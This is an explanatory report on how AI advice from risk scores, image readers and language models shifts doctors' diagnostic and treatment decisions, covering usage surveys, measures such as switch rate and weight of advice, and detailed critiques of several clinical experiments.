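# How AI advice changes doctors' decisions, and the human factors of doctor-AI teamwork

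## What does it mean for AI to influence a doctor's decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise doctors on how likely a patient is to get worse, where to look on a scan, which disease might explain a set of symptoms, and which drug to prescribe and at what dose. These systems are a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a specific patient but leaves the decision to them. "AI advice" covers any output of an AI system that is relevant to a patient's care, whether it is a number, a mark on an image or a paragraph of text.

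AI influences a doctor's decision when she decides differently than she would have without its advice. Researchers can't observe this difference directly, because the same doctor can't meet the same patient for the first time twice, once with the advice and once without. They have to approximate the comparison, and their choice of approximation limits what they can find.

### Three kinds of tool

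A risk score uses entries in a patient's record (age, blood pressure, blood tests, earlier illnesses) to estimate the probability of an event, such as death or an emergency admission, within a set time. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes models, trained on tens of millions of electronic health records, that forecast future diagnoses without retraining for each condition. Some tools also compare treatments. The AI Clinician, which clinicians tried out in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), uses the outcomes of past patients to predict the effects of different treatment strategies.

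An AI image reader analyzes a scan, X-ray or photograph and marks a suspicious area, gives a probability of disease, or does both.

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that learn from text and answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors use both general chatbots and medical products such as OpenEvidence, a US platform that searches journals and guidelines and returns a written answer with links to its sources. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays reporting by NBC News, gives two examples. One physician asked whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a drug. Another used the platform to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray.

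AI products built for medicine do not always give better answers than general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* covers a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the general models scored between 90.2% and 97.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%. The general models also did better on 100 real questions from physicians, judged by twelve clinicians who did not know which tool had produced each answer. The study measured the quality of the advice but did not test how it affected doctors' decisions about patients.

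Influence is easier to measure when the AI's advice is a number, because researchers can calculate how far the doctor moved towards it. An LLM may instead return four options with reservations about each, which makes it much less clear what "following the advice" would mean.

### One patient, from first judgement to final decision

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The doctor listens to his chest, looks at his X-ray and concludes that he has bronchitis. She estimates a 20% chance that he will get worse at home and need a hospital bed, and her initial decision is to send him home to rest.

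Then an AI image reader marks a faint shadow low in the man's right lung. She looks again, agrees, and changes the diagnosis to pneumonia. A risk score puts his chance of needing a bed at 60%. She thinks this is too high, because he looks well and the score doesn't take that into account, but she raises her own estimate to 30%. She then asks a chatbot which antibiotic suits someone with his kidney disease, and checks the suggested drug and dose against the hospital's guideline. Her final decision is to admit him for the night and start the antibiotic. This differs from her initial decision, so it counts as a switch.

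The mark on the X-ray led her to re-examine evidence she already had. The score shifted her estimate part of the way. The chatbot filled in a detail she had not yet decided, so a researcher who counted only reversed decisions would miss its influence. Her use of the score resembles what *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* reports about the clinicians who found the AI Clinician most useful. They treated its output as one more piece of evidence to consider alongside their own assessment.

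### Diagnosis and management

The doctor made two kinds of decision about this man. Deciding that he had pneumonia was a diagnosis. Choosing the night in hospital, the drug and the dose was management reasoning, which means deciding what to do for a patient. *Management reasoning scripts* quotes the formal definition, in which clinicians combine clinical information, medical knowledge, preferences and circumstances to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources. Doing nothing for now also counts, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* lists it as "watchful waiting".

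*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* likens diagnosis to a classification task, often with a single right answer, whereas management often has no right answer and involves weighing the risks of one course against those of another. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* adds that the patient takes part in management. Whether a man with pneumonia should stay in the hospital overnight depends a great deal on what he wants, particularly if he has a wife at home who relies on him, though his wishes have no bearing on the diagnosis. The doctor also has to monitor treatment and adjust it over time.

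Influence on treatment is harder to judge than influence on diagnosis. A later scan or laboratory culture may show whether the doctor was right to change "bronchitis" to "pneumonia", but two competent colleagues could still disagree about whether to admit the patient. An experiment on treatment decisions therefore needs a panel of experts to score the possible plans, and its results depend partly on the panel's judgment.

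### Human factors

Human factors is the study of how people, tools, tasks and workplaces interact, and its practitioners use it to design safe and effective work. In the case above, a human-factors researcher would ask questions that have little to do with the software's accuracy, such as whether the mark appeared before or after the doctor had looked at the X-ray, and how many other patients were waiting. The researcher would also ask whether the doctor could see why the score was so high, and who would be held responsible if she sent the man home despite a score of 60% and he came back worse.

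Research on AI advice often uses two terms from this field. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and neglect information that contradicts it. Experimenters provoke it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice. Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's own ability after a period of working with AI.

### How many doctors use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% in 2023. The survey report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), shows that the 81% combines two groups: 72% of physicians picked at least one AI use from a list of 17, and another 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The 72% is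 therefore the better figure for actual use. It is up from 48% in 2024 and slightly less than double the 2023 figure.

Much of this use is for reading and paperwork. Thirty-nine per cent of the physicians used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, three times the share in 2024, and 28% used it to document billing codes, charts or visit notes. The share using it for assistive diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%.

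The survey has no separate figure for treatment plans. The closest item, at 30%, is "discharge instructions, care plans, and/or progress notes". EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reported that 30% of physician AI users "use it to create treatment plans". The item doesn't support that claim, because a doctor who only drafts progress notes with AI would tick the same box. The 30% is also a share of everyone who answered the question, not just AI users.

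Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked about treatment more directly in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, a January 2026 survey of 1,004 British general practitioners (GPs). Just over half (522) used generative AI, the family of systems that includes LLMs, in clinical practice; earlier surveys had found 20% in 2024 and 25% in 2025. Of the 522 users, 139 (27%) used it for treatment options and 145 (28%) for differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. Each group was about 14% of all the GPs surveyed. Locums, who fill in at other doctors' practices, used it for treatment options more often than practice partners did (36% of users against 21%). Respondents volunteered through a single website for doctors and each received a £7.50 voucher. Blease and colleagues warn that the sample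 may lean towards GPs who are comfortable with digital tools.

Both surveys rely on what doctors say about themselves, but a study in the medical journal *JAMA* used records of what clinicians typed. This study was the source of the October 2026 reports about 950,000 clinicians. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, researchers there and at Brigham and Women's Hospital examined queries to OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026 and used an LLM to sort them by purpose. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians and the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

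Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of the queries, though TechTarget presents the figure as a share of physicians. Treatment and management made up 33.1% of physicians' queries on this platform, more than twice the share for diagnosis (13.9%). Doctors also often asked about fields other than their own, and about 70% of surgeons' queries had nothing to do with surgery. This seems important for influence, because a doctor asking about an unfamiliar field presumably has less knowledge to check the answer against.

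The study covers only one company's product. That company supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, though it did not fund the research. A more important limit is that a doctor's query does not show what the doctor decided. Anupam Jena, the corresponding author, told Harvard Medical School that information on how AI use affects patients remains limited, and the study did not examine that question.

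*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early evaluations, found that the platform often reinforced clinical decisions without changing them. Reinforcement may still matter. A wavering doctor who reads a confident answer that agrees with her may order one fewer test. The most common measure of influence would not detect this effect, because her plan is the same before and after.

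### Measuring how far the advice moved the doctor

That measure is the switch rate, the share of cases in which the doctor's final decision differs from the initial one. Readers need to know which cases the rate covers, because when the AI agrees with the doctor, its advice gives her no reason to switch. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), which tests methods for building AI advisers on cases of heart disease diagnosis, therefore counts output as advice only when it disagrees with the expert, and calculates the acceptance rate from those cases alone. If a tool disagrees with doctors in 10 cases out of 100 and they switch in 5 of those, the switch rate is 5% over all cases and 50% over the disagreements.

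When the judgement is a number, researchers can use a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight is the share of the gap between the doctor's first estimate and the AI's that she crossed. In the emergency department example, she began at 20%, the AI's score was 60% and she ended at 30%, so the weight is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means she did not move, 0.5 means she moved halfway to the AI's figure, and 1 means she adopted it.

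The ratio can give weights above 1 or below 0. If the doctor's first estimate is 20%, the score is 22% and she ends at 25%, the weight is 2.5, which has no sensible meaning. If she reacts against a score of 60% and drops to 15%, the weight is negative. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment outside medicine, takes a typical approach. It leaves out cases in which the first forecast and the advice are less than five units apart, and it sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. A person who moved away from the advice therefore gets a 0, the same as a person who ignored it. Participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to one kind of AI adviser and 0.44 to a human expert.

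Some participants in the same experiment saw two AI recommendations at once, one from "enterprise" AI and one from "personal" AI. When their final forecasts were modelled as a mixture, the weights were 0.35 on the person's own first forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI's and 0.28 on the personal AI's. Doctors can be in a similar position when their hospital has installed one tool and they carry another on their phones.

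Weight of advice and the switch rate can differ because the same shift in estimate may change one doctor's decision but not another's. Suppose the doctor admits anyone whose risk she puts above 25%. Her move from 20% to 30% then turns a discharge into an admission. A colleague who admits only above 40% could make the same move, with the same weight of 0.25, and still send the man home.

### A hundred decisions

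Neither measure shows whether the doctor was right to change her judgment. To find out, researchers need cases with a known answer, sorted by who was right at first. The table does this for 100 invented yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. The doctor is right at first in 70 of them. The AI is right in 75, including 55 of the 70 that the doctor gets right and 20 of the 30 that she gets wrong.

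| Doctor's initial decision | AI advice | Cases | Doctor switches | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 16 | 74 |

Because the decision is yes-or-no, the doctor and the AI disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 35 cases. In 20 of these, the AI is right. The doctor adopts its answer in half of them and gains 10 right answers. In the other 15, she is right and the AI is wrong. She adopts its answer in 40% of them and loses 6 right answers. She ends with 70 + 10 − 6 = 74 right answers, which is better than she did alone and slightly worse than the AI.

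The 6 cases are examples of over-reliance, which means following AI advice that is wrong. The 10 helpful corrections that she turned down are examples of under-reliance, which means rejecting AI advice that is right. One doctor can do both in the same afternoon, and this is probably normal. Telling her to trust the AI more would reduce her under-reliance but increase her over-reliance.

The doctor's final score is 70 + 20*a* − 15*h*, where *a* is the share of helpful corrections she adopts and *h* is the share of harmful ones. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, *a* and *h* are equal and her score is 70 + 5*a*, which reaches the AI's own score of 75 only if she adopts every correction. To beat the AI, she has to adopt a larger share of the helpful corrections than of the harmful ones. If *h* is 0.4, for example, she needs to adopt at least 12 of the 20 helpful corrections. If she adopted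 all 20 and none of the 15 harmful ones, she would score 90. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the aim of adopting good advice and rejecting bad advice. On accuracy alone, the possible 15-point gain over the AI is the argument for keeping a doctor in the decision.

The table also shows why a switch rate alone is not enough to judge whether AI advice helped. The doctor switched in 16 of 100 cases. If all 16 switches had been helpful, she would have finished with 86 correct decisions. If 15 had been harmful and one helpful, she would have finished with 56. A report that "doctors changed 16% of their decisions after AI advice" would be accurate in both cases.

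In the 10 cases where both the doctor and the AI were wrong, the doctor does not switch, so by most measures the AI has had no influence. But the AI's agreement may make her slower to reconsider her mistake when the patient fails to improve.

### Two ways to set up the experiment

Experimenters mostly use vignettes, which are written or filmed cases that stand in for real patients. They can give the same vignette to hundreds of doctors and establish the right answer in advance, without risking harm to patients. Evidence from ordinary care is scarcer. A review that Stanford Medicine cites found that only 5% of more than 500 medical AI studies used real patient data, while nearly half used medical exam-style questions.

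In a before-and-after design, each doctor reads the case, records an initial decision, sees the AI advice and records a final decision. Calculating any number in the table above requires this design, because it is the only way to know what a particular doctor thought before seeing the advice. It also needs fewer participants, since each doctor serves as her own comparison. But the procedure may change the behaviour under study. A doctor who has recorded an initial decision may defend it, or she may guess that the experimenters expect her to change it and do so. She also gets a second look at the case, and some people change their minds on a second look regardless of the advice. Experimenters can check for this by giving another group the second look without any AI advice.

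In a separate-group design, researchers randomly assign doctors to see the advice or work unaided, then compare the two groups' decisions. This is closer to a clinic where the score is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record. It captures the whole effect of the advice, including any part the doctor does not notice. With the invented numbers, the unaided group would be right in 70% of cases and the aided group in 74%. Researchers would not be able to tell that this 4-point gain came from 10 good switches and 6 bad ones.

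Researchers can recover some of the missing information by splitting the cases according to whether the AI was right. In the 75 cases with correct advice, unaided doctors would get 55 right (73%) and aided doctors 65 (87%). In the 25 cases with wrong advice, unaided doctors would get 15 right (60%) and aided doctors 9 (36%). This comparison shows that wrong advice does harm, but it cannot show which doctors were misled. The groups also have to be large because doctors differ considerably.

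Comparing doctors who have AI advice with doctors who don't can reveal influence that the switch rate misses. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave clinicians vignettes of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The possible treatments formed a two-dimensional grid, and experts had scored the quality of each cell, so the study did not need a single right answer. The study then measured how much more often clinicians with AI chose a treatment that the AI had mentioned, one next to it on the grid, or some other, compared with clinicians without AI. A clinician who reads the advice and chooses a neighbouring treatment has not adopted the advice, and might honestly report that she decided on her own, but the advice may still have influenced her choice.

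AI advice can also influence a doctor indirectly, through the patient. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long field experiment that randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot, then compared patients with and without access who saw the same physician. Clinical decisions shifted toward the chatbot's advice. Spending on medication fell and spending on diagnosis rose modestly, while total spending did not change. Patients with access were also 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the same hospital within two weeks, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

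Physicians may often be unaware of such influence. In the AMA survey, 30% of physicians believed most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so. A before-and-after test of the physician would not detect this influence, because the patient read the advice before the consultation.

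## Do doctors change their minds about treating a patient after AI advice?

Doctors do change treatment decisions after AI advice, but how often depends on their initial judgment and on what the AI recommends. *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that separates these two influences. Each doctor recorded an initial decision, saw randomly assigned advice, and then recorded a final decision.

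Starting in May 2023, the researchers invited a random sample of 10,000 US doctors in family or internal medicine and offered a $10 gift code for a completed survey. The results include 420 of them, or about one in 24. These participants had been in practice for 18 years on average, and 19% had used AI in their clinical work.

Each doctor read about a 33-year-old woman. Half the doctors read that she had symptoms of depression, and rated on a five-point scale whether she was a good candidate for an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. The other half read that she had symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and rated whether she was a good candidate for referral to a formal assessment. The doctors then read a short or a long description of MedAssist, an imaginary AI tool that scores patients from their records. Finally they saw the tool's recommendation, which was either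 to treat or not to treat, and answered yes or no to whether they would prescribe or refer. ("Treat" covers both here.)

Ryan and colleagues published percentages and odds without head counts, but their figures fit only one set of whole numbers:

| Initial decision | AI advice | Doctors | Switched | Said they would have decided differently without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat | Treat | 30 | 20 (66.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
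| Do not treat | Do not treat | 33 | 6 (18.2%) | 2 (6.1%) |
| Treat | Do not treat | 181 | 39 (21.5%) | 48 (26.5%) |
| Treat | Treat | 176 | 8 (4.5%) | 12 (6.8%) |

The 66.7% figure comes from only 30 doctors. Most of the sample (357 of 420) thought from the start that the woman should have treatment, so few could be persuaded to switch to it. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%. Over the whole sample, 73 doctors (17%) switched.

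The case had no agreed right answer, so none of these switches counts as over-reliance or as a helpful correction.

### Switching when the AI agreed

Fourteen doctors changed their decision even though the AI had agreed with them. Their switches indicate how often doctors in the experiment would have changed their decision without the AI advising it. Some of them probably reconsidered. Others may have appeared to switch without changing their minds, because they gave a rating at first and a yes or no at the end.

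In the published plan for the experiment, *Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024) counted the bottom three points of the scale as a "no", including the third, "neither disagree nor agree". The later analysis probably used the same cut-off. If so, a doctor who started with no firm view and ended by choosing to prescribe was counted as having reversed a refusal.

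Some doctors switched even when the advice agreed with their first answer, so estimating the effect of the advice means subtracting their switching rate from the rate among doctors who received opposing advice. Among doctors who first said no to treatment, 66.7% switched after advice to treat and 18.2% after advice not to treat, a difference of 48.5 percentage points. Among those who first said yes, 21.5% switched after advice not to treat and 4.5% after advice to treat, a difference of 17.0 points. The advice was assigned at random, so these differences are a fair estimate of its effect.

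Because every doctor in the experiment saw advice of some kind, these figures don't estimate what would happen if a clinic installed the tool. If the AI's agreement kept some doctors from reconsidering, the subtraction removes too little background switching and makes the advice's effect look somewhat larger than it would in a comparison with no advice.

### Why "nine times as likely" is wrong

Ryan and colleagues write that doctors who first decided against treatment were "9-fold more likely" to switch when the AI recommended treatment than when it agreed with them. The 9 is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of doctors who switched divided by the number who didn't, whereas a rate divides by all the doctors. When the AI advised treatment, 20 doctors switched and 10 did not, so the odds were 20/10 = 2. When it advised against treatment, 6 switched and 27 did not, so the odds were 6/27 = 0.22.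 Dividing 2 by 0.22 gives 9.

In ordinary English, "likely" refers to rates. The ratio of the rates is 66.7/18.2, so doctors were about 3.7 times as likely to switch. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* explains that the odds ratio is close to the ratio of rates when an event is rare (below about 10%), but that the two differ more as the event becomes common. In its example, 85% of patients survive on a drug and 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

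The odds ratio of 9 is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.8 to 28.9. The same counts give an interval of roughly 1.7 to 7.9 for the ratio of rates. If three of the 20 doctors who switched had kept their first answer, the odds ratio would have been 5.9. The data leave little doubt that the advice affected these doctors, but the estimate is too imprecise to state the size of the effect to even one significant figure.

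### Advice to treat and advice not to treat

The paper's main claim is that AI advice to treat a patient changes doctors' decisions, while advice not to treat has little or no effect. The abstract reports "no difference" in switching among doctors whom the AI advised not to treat. That result comes from comparing the 18.2% who switched after first saying no with the 21.5% who switched after first saying yes, a difference well within chance.

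The 21.5% rate counts the 39 doctors who had wanted to treat but decided not to after the AI advised against it. The 18.2% rate counts the six doctors who had not wanted to treat, read advice that agreed with them, and then treated anyway. Because the first group moved towards the AI's advice and the second moved away from it, the similarity between the two rates doesn't show whether the advice worked.

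A better comparison is between doctors who made the same initial decision but received different advice. Of those who first chose to treat, 95.5% still did so when the AI agreed, and 78.5% did when it advised against treatment. This 17-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, as the paper's odds ratios show. Advice not to treat changed more decisions in total than advice to treat (39 versus 20), because many more doctors had initially favoured treatment.

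Some asymmetry remains. Advice to treat raised the switch rate by 48.5 percentage points (plausible range 27 to 70), while advice not to treat raised it by 17.0 (10 to 24), and the ranges do not overlap. The asymmetry disappears in relative terms, because advice to treat multiplied the switch rate by 3.7 and advice not to treat multiplied it by 4.7, from a very low base. The difference in points is more useful for a clinic that wants to know how many patients would get a different decision.

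Ryan and colleagues suggest that doctors may worry more about the patient and their own legal liability when they decline a treatment the software explicitly recommends than when they treat against its advice. They add that the next steps in these cases carried fairly little risk, which would make it easier to decide to treat. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

Two more ordinary explanations may account for a good part of the gap. The first is that the two kinds of advice differed in strength. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about the same 420 doctors, reports that the screen showed a score in the 95th percentile with advice to treat and a score in the 52nd with advice not to treat. A doctor who has just examined a depressed patient and decided on a drug has little reason to drop the plan because the patient scored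 just above the median. To test the effect of the advice's direction alone, the researchers would have needed to pair "do not treat" with a score near the 5th percentile.

The "no" group may also have included doctors who ticked the middle of the scale. If so, some of the 30 were undecided, and a recommendation could sway them without reversing a decision. The doctors in the "yes" group had all agreed that the patient was a good candidate, so they should be harder to sway, whichever way the advice points.

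Advice that favours action can be right. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* tested emergency physicians on chest X-rays of patients who might have a collapsed lung. After seeing the AI's reading, the physicians said they would order more CT scans, and most of the increase was in patients who had the condition. But the AI's output was correct in every case, so the experiment could not show how many needless scans false alarms would cause.

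### What doctors said had influenced them

After the final decision, Ryan and colleagues asked the doctors whether they would have decided differently without MedAssist. Of the 30 who had first decided against treatment and then read advice to treat, 20 switched, but only eight of the 30 answered yes. So at least 12 doctors changed their decision straight after reading the advice but did not credit it with the change.

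The researchers also measured what they call "fidelity". They took each doctor's final decision, reversed it if she said she would have decided differently without the AI, and checked whether the result matched her first assessment. Among doctors who first said no, the odds of a match were 10.6 times as high when the AI had agreed with them as when it had recommended treatment. Many of those it had advised to treat said they would have made a different decision without the AI from the one they had reported a few minutes earlier.

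Ryan and colleagues propose that these doctors were less aware of the AI's influence or less willing to admit it. They also raise the issue of liability. A doctor who changes her mind because of AI advice may want the final decision to look like her own, and they write that some may have felt a need to "cover their tracks", intentionally or not.

The rest of the table makes these explanations less convincing. Among doctors who first said yes and then read advice not to treat, 39 switched and 48 said that they would have decided differently without the AI, so the gap is reversed. If fear of liability made doctors hide the AI's influence, they should have underreported it here too, since withholding an antidepressant because of a score seems at least as hard to defend as prescribing one. Over the whole sample, 73 doctors switched and 70 said that the AI had changed their decision, which does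 not suggest that doctors generally denied its influence.

A simpler explanation is that some doctors may have been undecided at first. A doctor who ticked "neither disagree nor agree" and later prescribed could honestly believe that she would have prescribed anyway, yet she would count as a switcher who denies being influenced. The question may also have confused some doctors. At least nine of the 48 gave answers that are hard to interpret. They had wanted to treat, read advice not to, treated anyway, and then reported that they would have done something else without the AI.

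Comparing the two papers shows a second mismatch between what doctors said and what they did. Kim and colleagues found that doctors deciding on a prescription reported relying more on their own examination, and less on the AI, than doctors deciding on a referral. The difference was small (0.15 of a point on a five-point scale) and came from an exploratory analysis. But Ryan and colleagues found that the type of decision made no difference to how the doctors actually decided. Doctors who had used or studied AI before agreed more strongly that its result had contributed to their decision, by about 0.3 of a point. They may have been more open to the advice, or just more comfortable admitting that they took it.

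When monitoring AI in a hospital, a questionnaire is a poor substitute for recording doctors' decisions before and after they see the AI's advice. The experiment provides weaker evidence that doctors conceal the AI's influence.

### GPT-4 and a patient with chest pain

MedAssist was fictional, and its advice consisted of a score and a recommendation. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used real output from GPT-4, the LLM behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, and a case with reference answers. They recruited 50 physicians in internal, family or emergency medicine, some still in training, through Stanford University email lists.

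Each physician watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient in their sixties. The patient had felt oddly tired and a little short of breath after a morning walk, but recovered after a few minutes' rest. The patient didn't think it was a big deal, but mentioned a father who had a heart attack in his early sixties. The video came with an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, that showed a subtle abnormality. Physicians were randomly assigned to see either a white man or a Black woman, and both actors followed the same script.

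The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about how urgently to act, how great the risk was, and which treatments to give. They could consult any resource except an LLM. After answering each of the first two questions, they read a GPT-4 response the researchers had prepared, and after each of the last two, they could ask the chatbot their own questions. They could then change their answer each time. When asking their own questions, many pasted in the whole case. Some asked the chatbot to check something they already believed, such as that a particular heart drug was unsafe for this patient, and some challenged it on why it had left out a drug.

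Accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points. Physicians who saw the white man went from an average of 1.9 right answers out of four to 2.6 (47% to 65%), and those who saw the Black woman went from 2.5 to 3.2 (63% to 80%). These averages are net of any switches from right to wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a switch rate to compare with the 66.7%.

Much of the gain came from the first question, about what to do with the patient now. The reference answer was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department, and only 12% of the physicians chose it at first. Another 62% preferred a daily low-dose aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have seen the patient again in a week. Nobody chose the most aggressive option, an urgent cardiac catheterization (threading a tube into the heart's arteries). Every mistake on this question was to do too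 little, so good advice could only push physicians to do more. The study supports the finding that doctors accept advice to do more, but it doesn't show whether they would accept advice to do less.

### The test for bias

Goh and colleagues tested whether AI advice helped one patient more than the other. They fitted a statistical model with an interaction term, which measures whether the improvement differed between the two groups, and found no significant difference (p = 0.88). The gap between the groups barely changed, from 0.62 of a question before the advice to 0.60 after.

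With 25 physicians in each group, the study could clearly detect only a large difference. The test was also narrower than the paper's conclusion that AI assistance can improve decisions "while maintaining equitable care". On the first two questions, every physician read the same prepared text, and GPT-4's suggestions stayed the same when the researchers varied the patient's race and gender in their prompts. The experiment therefore tested whether physicians respond differently to the same advice depending on who the patient is. Worse advice from the model about Black women would be a separate problem, which the physicians in this study did not encounter.

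The gap is odd because it favoured the Black woman. The videos came from *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), which found the opposite among 840 clinicians: 22% recommended the emergency department for the white man and 14% for the Black woman. Goh and colleagues suggest that their physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call, or that this kind of bias varies between studies.

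### The advice or the second look?

The study randomized only the patient's identity. All 50 physicians saw GPT-4's advice, so there was no comparison group that reconsidered the case without it, and some of the 18 points could have come from thinking again. The physicians also knew from the consent process that the study was about how an AI system might influence their decisions, which could have made them more likely to change an answer.

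Centola and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison. Their control group watched the same videos and answered the same question about urgency three times, with no new information in between. The share choosing the emergency department rose by one percentage point for the white man and three for the Black woman, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. The clinicians' estimates of the patient's risk did not become more accurate either. Their recommendations did shift towards more urgent care, but they overshot the right answer, and the share recommending catheterization rose by 3.1 points.

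So a second look alone seems to do little for this case. The comparison is inexact because those clinicians had two minutes per round and earned $30 only if their final answer was right, whereas Goh's physicians could consult reference works while a researcher watched. It also leaves out the two questions about drug treatment, which have no control group.

Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the advice may have told some physicians about an ECG abnormality they appear to have missed. The physicians had to read the ECG themselves, but GPT-4 could not accept images at the time, so the researchers gave it a written description of the tracing that included the abnormality. Advice that mentioned it would have given those physicians new information about the patient as well as a recommendation.

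Goh and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because the patient would score "moderate" on a standard scale of cardiac risk with or without the ECG finding. That establishes the right risk category, but not why physicians changed their answers. Centola and colleagues later gave their participants an explanation that cites the ECG abnormality as part of the case for same-day testing. A physician who learned of the abnormality from the chatbot had a good reason to change her mind, and she would have had the same reason if a colleague had pointed it out.

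AI advice increased the agreement of Goh's physicians with a reference answer. The study did not measure patient outcomes, because the patients were two actors, but the university's own news report, Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024), described the result as "better outcomes for the patients". The reference answer is also debatable on the question of urgency. Centola and colleagues repeated their analysis with the stress test counted as correct too, because some clinicians might reasonably start with a less aggressive plan for a patient with unusual symptoms. By that standard, 74% of Goh's physicians were right before they saw any advice.

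GPT-4's answer stayed the same during the experiment in 2023, but when the researchers gave ChatGPT the same case in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. Most of the physicians had initially chosen the stress test, so this advice would have agreed with them.

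## How does AI advice affect drug choices, doses and cancer plans?

A doctor prescribing a drug for depression must choose among about two dozen. A doctor treating sepsis must decide how much fluid to give each hour, and a cancer team must choose between surgery, radiation and drugs, or combine them. Experiments show that AI advice often shifts these choices, but they provide much less clear evidence on whether the patients would have been better off.

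### Judging a choice when several are acceptable

Many of these decisions have no single correct answer. *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records* notes that US guidelines suggest four first-line classes of antidepressant. Average response rates are similar across classes, but individuals vary widely, and a drug may take 4 to 12 weeks to show an effect. The patient's later health doesn't show whether the choice was the best one, because nobody can see how she would have done on a different drug. In intensive care, it is also hard to link a patient's outcome to one hour's dose, because that dose is only one of many decisions during a long stay.

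Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. They may ask a panel of experts to rate the options, then count how often doctors choose the panel's preferred ones. They may measure how much doctors' decisions differ, because a patient's treatment should not depend too much on who is on duty. Or they may measure how far the doctor's dose is from the AI's.

The spread between doctors' doses and their distance from the AI's dose can both shrink while care gets worse. Suppose five doctors would give the same patient 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 ml of fluid an hour. The AI recommends 300, and they all adopt it, so both measures fall to zero. But if the patient has a failing heart and should get only 100, four of the five doctors have moved to a worse dose. An expert panel might notice this.

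### Choosing an antidepressant

In August 2019, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, for *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They showed each clinician 17 scenarios based on five invented patients. Every patient had already tried one SSRI without success and had a condition that made some drugs unsuitable.

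The clinicians chose a drug unaided in five scenarios and with advice in the other 12. The researchers wrote the advice but presented it as the output of AI models. It listed five drugs, including a top recommendation, with scores for how likely the patient was to stay on each. In eight of those 12 scenarios, the top recommendation was a drug the panel considered best. In the other four, it was a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

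Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's score was the panel's most common rating for the drug she chose.

| Advice | Clinicians' average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.357 |
| Correct | 0.384 |
| Wrong | 0.299 |
| Correct and wrong together | 0.356 |

Wrong advice lowered the scores, while the small rise after correct advice could easily be due to chance. The two effects cancelled out, so the clinicians did no better with the AI than without it. Someone who took the top recommendation every time would have scored 0.667.

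Clinicians' average score after correct advice was surprisingly low, at 0.384. The panel's favourite drug was at the top of the list, and choosing it earned a full point, so clinicians must have turned down the recommended drug in at least 62% of these scenarios.

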